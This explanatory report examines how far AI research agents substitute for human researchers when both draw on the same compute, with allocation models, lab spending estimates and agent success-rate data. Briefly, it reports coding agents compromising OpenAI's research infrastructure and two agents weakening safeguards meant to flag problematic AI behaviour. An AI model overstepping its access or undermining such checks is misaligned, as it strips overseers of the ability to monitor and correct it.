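# How far AI research agents replace human researchers when both use the same compute

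## Agents, researchers and the compute both of them use

AI laboratories develop new models with skilled researchers and large stocks of specialised chips. They now also use research agents, which are AI systems that carry out research or programming tasks over many steps, running code and tools by themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning an agent that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced person several days. Agents run on the same chips as the researchers' experiments, so how far they can replace people depends on how much of this shared compute they use, as well as on how good they are.

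Suppose a laboratory has a thousand chip-hours left to give out this week (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). A researcher wants them for experiments. The laboratory could instead use them to run agents, which would plan their own experiments and need chip-hours for those too.

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave human experts and AI models the same open-ended problems in AI research, and allowed each attempt up to 40 hours on one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Those 40 hours cost $100 at their assumed price of $2.50 an hour. In one version of the test, a single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 designed the experiments and wrote the code. Its use of the model cost another $101 per attempt on average, about as much as the experiments. A thousand chip-hours, worth $2,500, would cover the experiments for 25 attempts by people who write their own code, or about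 12 attempts by the agent with its model use included. The conversion from dollars to chips is rough, because $101 is what an outside customer pays, and a laboratory running its own model probably uses fewer chips than that sum would rent.

The agent is far cheaper than a human expert once salaries are counted. An attempt cost an average of $9,123 for the experts, whose time was priced at $119 an hour, and $282 for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Both figures include the cost of a separate AI coder that wrote the programs. The agent still uses more compute per attempt, so a laboratory that cannot get more chips has to compare the two by compute rather than dollars.

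### Three uses of compute

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips, which laboratories measure in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or rental cost. Training compute is used for the final training run of a released model, and experimental compute for trial runs that test research ideas. Agent compute is what a laboratory uses to run its own research agents. It is a form of inference compute, which is compute used to run finished models. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent compute a day at public prices, about the cost of renting ten H100s for 24 hours. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that laboratories keep a more detailed account, with separate entries for the stages of training, for evaluation and for serving customers, which uses the same chips as research.

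Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the three uses of compute separately. Training compute makes the next AI model more capable. Experimental and agent compute help improve algorithms. Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency, so the laboratory needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability.

Other writers use "compute" to mean only one of the three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the word only for inference compute and leaves open whether a shortage of experimental compute could hold research back. That shortage is the main concern of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). Two papers can thus reach opposite conclusions about a "compute bottleneck" while discussing different kinds of compute.

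Chips can move between projects quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra-class models for security reasons, and in the following week the chips allotted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on those models fell by 59.2 percent. The allotment for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. Running an agent for an hour therefore means giving up the best experiment the laboratory could have run on the same chips, and that experiment may be worth much more than the chips' rental price.

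### People and agents compete twice

Researchers can read, think and write code without chips, but they need chips to test whether an idea works. Agents that take over the programming do not remove this need and may well increase it, because people who spend less time on code have more ideas ready to test. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as the use of coding agents grew, although the company's stock of chips had grown too. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. People and agents therefore compete for chips to run their experiments as well as for tasks.

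Whitfill and Wu express the labour side of this in one equation:

L = H + AK/c

Here L is total research labour, H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute spent on agents, and c is the compute needed to run one agent that works as well as a person. A is the quality of the algorithms, and a higher A means that each unit of compute produces more research labour. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of agent work that matches one human researcher on tasks the agent can do. If a laboratory has 100 researchers, A is 1 and each agent needs 50 chips, then giving 5,000 chips to agents adds 100 researcher-equivalents and doubles the laboratory's research labour. If A doubles, the same chips add 200 researcher-equivalents.

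The equation assumes an agent that can replace a researcher at everything, a supposition Whitfill and Wu make about some future system. It also does not account for where the 5,000 chips come from. A laboratory with a fixed stock has to take them from training, experiments or serving customers.

### Six phases of research work

Economists who study automation usually start from a list of tasks. The standard one is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy, but its entries for computer research are too broad to help much here. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more detailed list for AI laboratories, with more than sixty tasks in six phases. The table follows one example through all six phases, the idea that a model learns better when its builders remove duplicated text from the training data.

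| Phase | What it covers | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Choose whether this idea deserves chips ahead of the others waiting |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Plan a comparison of two small models, one of them trained on the filtered text |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the filter and the training program |
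| Run | Training and test runs, hardware | Watch both runs and restart one that fails |
| Analyze | Experiments and models | Check whether the gap between the two models is larger than chance would produce |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, decisions | Write a memo with the main findings |

An agent uses agent compute in every phase it works on. Experimental compute goes mostly into the run phase, and the comparison of the two small models takes the same amount whether a person or an agent planned it. The other phases affect the chip budget by changing how many runs the laboratory needs. That number depends largely on research judgement: choosing problems, deciding which experiments to spend compute on, and knowing which results to trust. Participants in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than coming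 up with ideas.

Epoch AI also rates each task on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large pieces under close direction and a person still makes the decisions. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. These ratings are the group's own judgement, and the list of tasks describes how people work now. Some tasks, such as writing memos, might disappear because agents may have other ways to inform each other. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could spend more of their time checking that experiments were set up and run correctly.

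### The elasticity of substitution

If agents multiply a laboratory's research labour by ten and its experimental compute stays the same, how much more research it produces depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. A team with more time to think can choose its experiments better, or try an idea on a small model first. Sceptics reply that somebody eventually has to test the idea in a run that takes a lot of compute.

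Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. Above 1 the two inputs are substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole. Whitfill and Wu use the standard formula for two inputs, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. With E for experimental compute it reads:

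$$F = \left(\gamma E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

F is research effort, the output of the formula. L is research labour from people and agents together, and γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the exponents no longer work, so F is instead the simpler product E^γ × L^(1 − γ).

In this example, the inputs have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and E stays at 1. With σ = 0.5, the inner exponents are −1 and the formula reduces to 2L/(L + 1). Raising labour from 1 to 10 then lifts output from 1 to 20/11, or about 1.8, and output can't exceed 2 however much labour is added. With σ = 2, the inner exponents are 0.5 and the formula becomes ((1 + √L)/2)². The same increase in labour then lifts output to about 4.3, and output has no upper limit as labour grows.

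| Labour (compute fixed at 1) | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Ceiling | 2 | none | none |

The three columns barely differ when labour only doubles, so a laboratory that has seen a modest increase will have trouble telling which column describes it. The difference becomes large only once agents do many times as much work as the staff.

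The calculations so far assume that the extra labour uses no compute. If the agents take half of the experimental compute, E falls to 0.5. With ten times the labour, output still reaches 3.7 if σ = 2. If σ = 0.5, output is 0.95, slightly less than the laboratory produced without agents, and even unlimited labour would only bring it back to 1. It is still unclear which case is closer to the truth, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1.

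The formula also treats labour as a simple sum. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and finds this implausible. The same doubt applies to many copies of a weak model. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output from a unit of compute on those tasks. The model also has a σ, but it measures how easily work on one research task makes up for missing work on another. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) uses similar quantities for research in any field: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks.

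### Automatable, automated, displaced

The claim that agents are replacing researchers can mean three things: that a task is automatable, meaning an agent can do it to the standard of a competent person; that it is automated, meaning a laboratory uses agents for it; or that researchers are displaced, meaning automation has taken work away from them. Studies of the wider economy also distinguish ability from use. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) uses labels from human judges to identify tasks exposed to AI, and separate labels based on millions of conversations with Claude to identify tasks that AI carries out.

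The price of compute can make a researcher cheaper than an agent, even for a task the agent could do. For example, a debugging task might take a researcher one hour, worth $119 at the rate in *TasteVal*, or an agent 30 chip-hours. If the laboratory can rent more chips at $2.50 per hour, the agent costs $75 and should do the debugging. If it cannot, and its next experiment is worth $5 per chip-hour, using the agent costs $150 in forgone research, so the researcher should do it.

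Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can by itself make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at an equal cost. They add that people might still do the work then, because of regulation or slow adoption. Their definition combines ability and cost, but it helps to consider the two separately, because a chip shortage makes an agent more expensive without making it less able.

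Chan and colleagues note that even as AI automates research tasks, the number of researchers could stay high or rise as long as some of the work still needs people, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable. One small example is OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Staff say coding agents are now very good at this kind of troubleshooting. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could work on other improvements to its systems.

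## How a laboratory divides its compute between experiments and agents

AI companies rarely disclose how they allocate their chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and agents one of the biggest unknowns in the economics of AI research, and ask companies to publish it. Outsiders can estimate what final training runs cost, and OpenAI has published a good deal about how much its researchers use agents, but these figures are not enough to work out how a company divides its compute.

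### Final training runs and everything else

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The $5 billion figure is based on documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that the accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8 percent. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024.

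The cost of the final runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and the high ones give $1.2 billion.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed what they spent on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the cost of training the models each company had released. They converted the number of arithmetic operations in each training run into chip-hours, then dollars. For example, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 1.1 million chip-hours on an H800 (a version of the H100 with slower connections) working at 25 percent of its peak speed, which costs about $2.2 million at $2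 per chip-hour. Across their ranges for speed and price, the same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

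MiniMax's higher share may be due to one product line, Hailuo. Denain and Wu could only estimate that the Hailuo 02 video model cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the company's share to about 12 percent, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research on Hailuo. In theory, a company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can learn from their publications or train on the output of their models. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds.

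The other 80 or 90 percent covers more than experiments. Besides trial runs and basic research, it includes models that a company trains but never releases, and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by other models). The percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because chips stand idle more often during experiments, while researchers debug a failed job or prepare the next one.

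Agents were probably a negligible part of these budgets. Even at the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. These budgets have since grown a great deal. OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI. For 2026, it has committed to spending about $50 billion on all compute, including serving customers, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly triple the 2025 total.

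### The share that goes to agents

The closest published figure to a share for agents is a growth rate in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a new family of models. It reports that the share of research compute devoted to "internal coding inference", meaning models writing code for the company's own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not publish the share itself, which must have started at 1 percent or less because it cannot exceed 100 percent. The effect on experiments could therefore range from almost nothing, if the share grew from 0.01 to 1 percent, to the loss of half the research compute, if it grew from 0.5 to 50 percent.

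The company's total use of agents, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), grew only about 22-fold over the same period. Each token may have taken several times more compute by the end, for instance because researchers had moved to larger models. The two figures may also cover different people. The token count seems to include departments such as sales and marketing, and use grew fastest in research. OpenAI reported that by June 2026, median use in the research department was 56 times its November 2025 level, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in the legal department.

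A 100-fold increase in six months means doubling about every 27 days, and a 56-fold increase in seven months means doubling about every five weeks. Emberson finds a similar pace in the dollar value of researchers' agent use (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). A share that doubles every month goes from 3 percent to 96 percent in five months, so no share can keep growing at this pace for long. After that, agent compute can grow only as fast as the stock of chips.

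Dollar values are an imperfect measure of chip use because they depend on what OpenAI charges outside customers. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest of the GPT-5.6 models, by 80 percent. A researcher who used Luna as much in August as in June would appear to have cut agent spending by 80 percent.

### What researchers at OpenAI use

According to OpenAI's September account of its own research, which Fortune (2026) called "unusually granular", the median researcher used more than $600 of agent compute a day in mid-August. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, enough to rent about 117 H100s for 24 hours. One of the human experts in *TasteVal* cost $952 for an eight-hour day, so the median researcher's agents cost somewhat less than such an expert, and the 90th-percentile researcher's agents cost about seven times as much as the expert.

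A tenth of researchers used at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths used at least $600, so the average was at least 0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600, or $940 a day.

As a rough guess, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers who use agents at this rate on 250 days a year would use at least $235 million of agent compute annually at public prices. That is 2.6 percent of the $9 billion projected for OpenAI's research and development in 2025. The headcount is invented, and the true average use per researcher could be several times this minimum. But OpenAI's budget has grown since 2025, and public prices probably exceed what the chips cost, which would both lower the share. Agents seem more likely to use a few percent of the budget than half of it, but these figures cannot rule out something in between.

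OpenAI also compares how long agents run with how long people work. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. That is nearly 25 hours, or about one agent running day and night for each person at work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. Some researchers run four or more agents at once, and the count includes agents that other agents start.

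eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An hour of running time counts the same whether it produces a working program or discarded code. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its data miss some agent use.

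*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November top researchers were using up to $23,000 of coding-agent compute a day. This figure cannot be compared directly with August's 90th-percentile figure of $7,000, because "top researchers" does not specify a percentile. If it did describe the 90th percentile, heavy use would have slightly more than tripled in three months, whereas doubling every month would have taken it to $56,000.

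### The allocation rule

A laboratory gets the most research from a fixed stock of chips when the last chip-hour in each use adds the same amount. If one more chip-hour of experiments would add more than the last chip-hour of agents does, the laboratory can increase its output by moving chip-hours from agents to experiments until both add the same amount.

The process stops because returns diminish. Researchers run their most promising experiments first, so each further experiment tends to be worth less. Agents also add less when research labour is already plentiful and there are few chips for testing its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues argue that each further unit of agent compute is also worth less if agent compute grows much faster than human labour and agents cannot do every part of research.

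Average output per chip-hour can mislead a laboratory about where to add compute. Even if agents have a higher average than experiments, the next chip may be more useful for experiments if the agents have run out of useful tasks. A laboratory also has to estimate what an experiment will teach it before running it, so it can judge only roughly where another chip would add more.

A small example shows how the rule works. The numbers are invented. Research output, F, depends on experimental compute and research labour:

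$$F = E^{0.5} \times \left(L + \frac{K - E}{c}\right)^{0.5}$$

K is the laboratory's total research compute, here 1,000 units. E is the part used for experiments, and the rest, K − E, runs agents. L is the number of human researchers, here 100, and c is the compute needed to run the equivalent of one researcher. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, K stood for agent compute alone and L for people and agents together. Their A, the quality of the algorithms, is part of c here. The example leaves out compute used for final training runs and for customers. It gives experiments and labour equal weight and sets the elasticity of substitution to 1.

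Without agents, all 1,000 units go to experiments and output is √(1,000 × 100), or about 316. Let c be 5. Moving the first unit to agents reduces output by about 0.16 through lost experiments and raises it by about 0.32 through extra labour. Each further unit brings a smaller gain and a larger loss. After 250 units, a unit adds about 0.22 to output in either use, so the laboratory should stop moving them. It then has 750 units for experiments, and its agents do the work of 50 researchers. Output is √(750 × 150), or about 335, which is 6 percent more than without agents.

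The general solution follows from setting the two marginal values equal. Write R for total labour, L + (K − E)/c. One more unit of experimental compute adds F/(2E), and one more unit of agent compute adds F/(2cR). These are equal when E = cR, which gives:

$$\text{compute for experiments} = \frac{K + cL}{2}, \qquad \text{compute for agents} = \frac{K - cL}{2}$$

The laboratory should give agents compute only if K − cL is positive, which means c must be below K/L, the compute per human researcher. Here, K/L is 10.

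| c | Compute for agents | Compute for experiments | Researcher-equivalents added | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | none |
| 8 | 100 | 900 | 12.5 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 250 | 750 | 50 | 6% |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 200 | 34% |
| 1 | 450 | 550 | 450 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 495 | 505 | 4,950 | 405% |

The gains are small at first. At c = 5, agents increase the laboratory's labour by half, but they also take a quarter of its experimental compute, which cancels most of the benefit. If the laboratory gave agents 500 units instead of 250, it would lose all of the benefit, because output would be √(500 × 200) = 316, the same as without agents.

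Agent compute can also grow much faster than research output. If c falls from 9.98 to 8, the best allocation for agents rises from 1 unit to 100, or from 0.1 to 10 percent of all compute, while output rises by 0.6 percent. In a real laboratory the change would be more gradual, because agents are worth running for some tasks long before others. Even so, the growth that OpenAI reported in July could result from a modest improvement in agents that had only just become worth running. OpenAI cautions that measures of adoption do not, on their own, measure research progress.

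More chips have a similar effect. If the laboratory's compute doubles to 2,000 units and it hires nobody, agents become worth running at any c below 20. With c at 15, the best amount of compute to give them rises from zero to 250 units. A company whose compute is growing much faster than its staff should therefore use more agents even if the models do not improve.

The agents' share never goes above half in the table, however little compute agents need, because experiments and labour have equal weights. If the exponent on experiments were 0.7 and the one on labour 0.3, agents would be worth running only at c below about 4.3. A laboratory with c = 5 should then run none, and one with c = 1 should give them 230 units of compute instead of 450.

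With equal weights, the rule E = cR also means that running an agent should use as much compute as the agent's experiments. The single agent in *TasteVal* came very close to this equal split, but only by coincidence, because Jaffe and Sherburn themselves set the limit on experiments.

### What determines the compute cost of an agent

OpenAI's figures for August give a hint of what c might be in dollars. Dividing an average of at least $940 a day by 3.1 agent-workdays gives at least $300 for eight hours of agent time at public prices. A researcher-equivalent would cost this much only if an agent got as much done in eight hours as a person does. If it got half as much done, the cost would double. OpenAI has not published how much an agent gets done relative to a person.

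Engineers can reduce c without making the model more capable. In July, OpenAI said it works in a "compute-constrained world" where demand for models grows faster than capacity, and listed changes that get more output from the same hardware. Some make the model run faster on each chip, and others stop agents from repeating work or filling their context with unnecessary text. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, made several of these improvements autonomously.

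When each agent uses less compute, a laboratory can end up devoting more compute to agents in total, because it runs more of them. In the example, when c falls from 5 to 4, the best allocation for agents rises from 250 units to 300, which is enough to run 50 percent more agents. The gain in output rises from 6 to 11 percent.

A laboratory can also use more compute to get faster or better work from its agents. GPT-5.6 has a setting called ultra that runs four agents in parallel by default. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of complex command-line work, ultra raised the score from 88.8 to 91.9 percent. OpenAI describes the setting as trading higher token use for stronger and faster results. That trade may suit a researcher whose expensive training run has stalled, since the idle chips cost more than the extra agents. It makes less sense for a routine task that can run overnight.

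### What happened when OpenAI restricted its newest models

In the summer of 2026, security problems forced OpenAI to move a large amount of compute at short notice. The episode shows that chips can easily be switched from one use to another, which is an assumption of the allocation rule.

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs relied on. It restored the service with significant new restrictions, and compute for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some work continued on Astra, its newest class of models, but most of that compute went to testing the new safeguards.

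On August 7, preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks led to further restrictions, which allowed researchers to run the model only in higher-security environments. The 59.2 percent fall in chips for Astra-class work came in the following week.

Astra-class models must have had about a quarter of the chips in the data beforehand, because only then would a 17.2 percent rise for other models offset about 85 percent of the fall in Astra-class work. For every 100 chips in use beforehand, the number used for Astra-class work fell from about 25 to 10, and the number used for other models rose from about 75 to 87. The total fell by only two or three chips.

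Reallocating chips was much harder in July than in August. The July shutdown affected the whole training system, so teams had to adapt before they could use the chips for other work. The August restrictions covered one class of models, and researchers had others ready to train. How quickly a laboratory can reallocate compute seems to depend on whether its other projects can use the same systems.

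The August figures cover a single week and have no comparison group. OpenAI says only that they are "consistent with substitution", which matches what its researchers reported. The figures show a shift between models within reinforcement learning, but no case of chips moving from experiments to agents. That move should be no harder technically, because both run on the same hardware.

An 85 percent offset in chips also does not mean that OpenAI kept 85 percent of the research's value. If the company had been following the allocation rule, moving the first chips off Astra would have lost almost nothing, because they were worth about as much elsewhere. Moving later chips would have lost more, because they would have come from more valuable Astra experiments and gone to less valuable work on older models.

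OpenAI concludes that whenever new controls restrict one use of compute within research, the compute will move to other research uses, and that debates about the pace of AI should cover what those uses are. In the worked example, if a regulator banned research agents, the laboratory would move their compute back to experiments and still use all 1,000 units, but its output would fall by about 6 percent if c were 5, and by about 43 percent if c were 1.

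## Research and programming tasks that agents now do

Research agents mainly write code, repair systems and monitor experiments, while people still choose what to research. OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to sort the tokens its coding agents produced between January and August 2026. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Every category grew over the following months, notably technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens.

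Token counts are a poor guide to who makes the decisions, though, because a training program may run to thousands of lines while cancelling an experiment takes one sentence. Planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents made half of a laboratory's decisions. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, which is better evidence of who decides.

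Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. The index weights tasks by the time people spend on them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which a person still supervises the work.

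*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement.

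### How often agents finish without help

OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would probably take a person, and an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. In the six months before the September report, however, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

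For its next report, in November, OpenAI updated the method and estimated how often agents completed tasks with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents therefore failed or needed help on just over half of the shorter tasks and about two-thirds of the longer ones.

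Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the increase since March does not show how much the agents themselves improved. If agents consistently succeeded at 70 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 10 to 50 percent would raise the overall success rate from 25 to 45 percent, an increase about as large as the one OpenAI measured for the shorter tasks. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which would tend to lower the measured rate.

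The median researcher's use of agent compute also rose about fourfold from mid-August to October, when it reached $2,400 a day at public prices. OpenAI lists a shift to more expensive models as one possible reason, and stronger models should succeed more often. According to EconoTimes, the $23,000 a day that Udinmwen gave for "top researchers" is the 90th percentile for October.

### AI judges and missing outcomes

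Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, succeeded in 76 percent of sessions on open-ended problems in May, up from about 26 percent six months earlier. In these problems, the hardest of four difficulty levels, the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A Claude model scores the sessions and counts one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections.

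Anthropic's 76 percent and OpenAI's 35 percent measure different things. Anthropic counts sessions, which may cover only part of a longer task, and sorts them by how open-ended they are rather than by how long they would take a person. The two companies also use different judges.

An AI judge can miss faults that don't show up in the record it reads. If the code breaks a week later, or the user gives up and rewrites it without complaint, the session may still look like a success. Users who trust the agent more may check its work less, so corrections could become rarer even if the code does not improve. When the judge and the agent are versions of the same model, both may overlook the same mistake.

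OpenAI's September charts also exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the classifier cannot tell whether agents succeeded at 20 tasks out of 100, and they succeeded at 40 of the other 80, the published rate is 50 percent, but the true rate could be from 40 to 60 percent. It is probably below 50 percent, because tasks with uncertain outcomes are likely to be hard to check, and agents tend to do worse on those.

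All these figures come from companies that sell the agents, and outsiders can verify little of the data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its reviewers saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other AI developers. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and framing.

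Comparisons between tasks within one company's data are more reliable than the absolute rates, because the same method produced the rates being compared. In OpenAI's November data, agents' rate of success without help ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

### Writing code

A researcher describes a code change and gives the agent access to the existing programs. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark, uses real bug reports from open-source projects and counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Within two years, models went from solving a few percent of these problems to nearly all of them.

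As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

People do not necessarily write less code than before, because the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80 percent of it, people would still be writing 1.6 times the total 2024 amount. If Claude wrote 87.5 percent, they would be writing as much as they did in 2024. However, Anthropic's description of daily work suggests that they write less, because engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work. One employee had not written any code for about five months.

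The number of lines is also a poor measure of their value. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that AI lets people easily produce large amounts of very low-value code. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Its staff do not fully agree about quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report complained of "AI slop".

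At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change before the company merges it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, which human engineers had missed. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. The extra code also puts pressure on the staff who run internal systems, and infrastructure engineers at OpenAI often use the word "deluge", according to the online publication Every.

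Agents did worst on code for inference and serving, which runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents completed 25 percent of these tasks without human intervention. The other 75 percent, which Udinmwen describes as failures, includes any tasks that agents completed after a researcher stepped in. If agents completed as many tasks with help as without it, half of the tasks ended in working code.

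The rate may be low partly because serving code has to be fast and correct across many chips at once. Some faults also appear only under heavy traffic, so a quick test on one machine would miss them. Agents can still do some of this work well, as GPT-5.6 Sol's efficiency improvements showed.

### Fixing infrastructure

When a system fails, an engineer gives the agent an error report and access to the affected machines. The agent proposes a cause, changes something and checks whether the fault has gone. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the incident and access to the cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would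 normally take two or three days.

Agents also make repairs that people would never have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors (failed requests to Anthropic's models) by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, or a little over one working day per fix. This work is automated in the sense used earlier, but if nobody would otherwise have done it, the agents did not replace human work.

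Agents have taken over some of the help that colleagues used to give each other. OpenAI counted the new posts each day in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and found that the number had declined. As far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. This decline and the falling attendance at office hours are some of the best evidence of displacement in the report, because they reflect what researchers did and don't depend on an AI judge. Agents may not have caused the whole decline, since better infrastructure would also reduce the number of questions, and researchers may ask each other privately. An Anthropic employee regrets losing such small favours and calls each one "a lost bid for human collaboration".

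Access to infrastructure also lets agents do damage. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report from October, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A test that checks only whether the system works again would not catch a side effect like this. For reasons like this, some teams keep a person in charge of the last step. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

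### Launching and watching runs

An agent can launch an experiment from a program and a list of settings. In the earlier example about duplicated text, it would start both training runs, monitor the error rates and system logs, and alert the researcher if the results looked wrong.

OpenAI estimates that agents completed 79 percent of their assigned monitoring tasks without human intervention. This figure doesn't measure the share of faults they caught. If 20 of 100 runs developed a fault, an agent that reported every run as healthy would be right 80 times but catch no faults. To judge a monitoring agent, a laboratory needs to know how many faults the agent misses and how many false alarms it raises.

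OpenAI's count of agent-workdays reached an average of 5.7 per researcher per day in October, but some of the increase may have come from agents that spent much of their time monitoring healthy runs.
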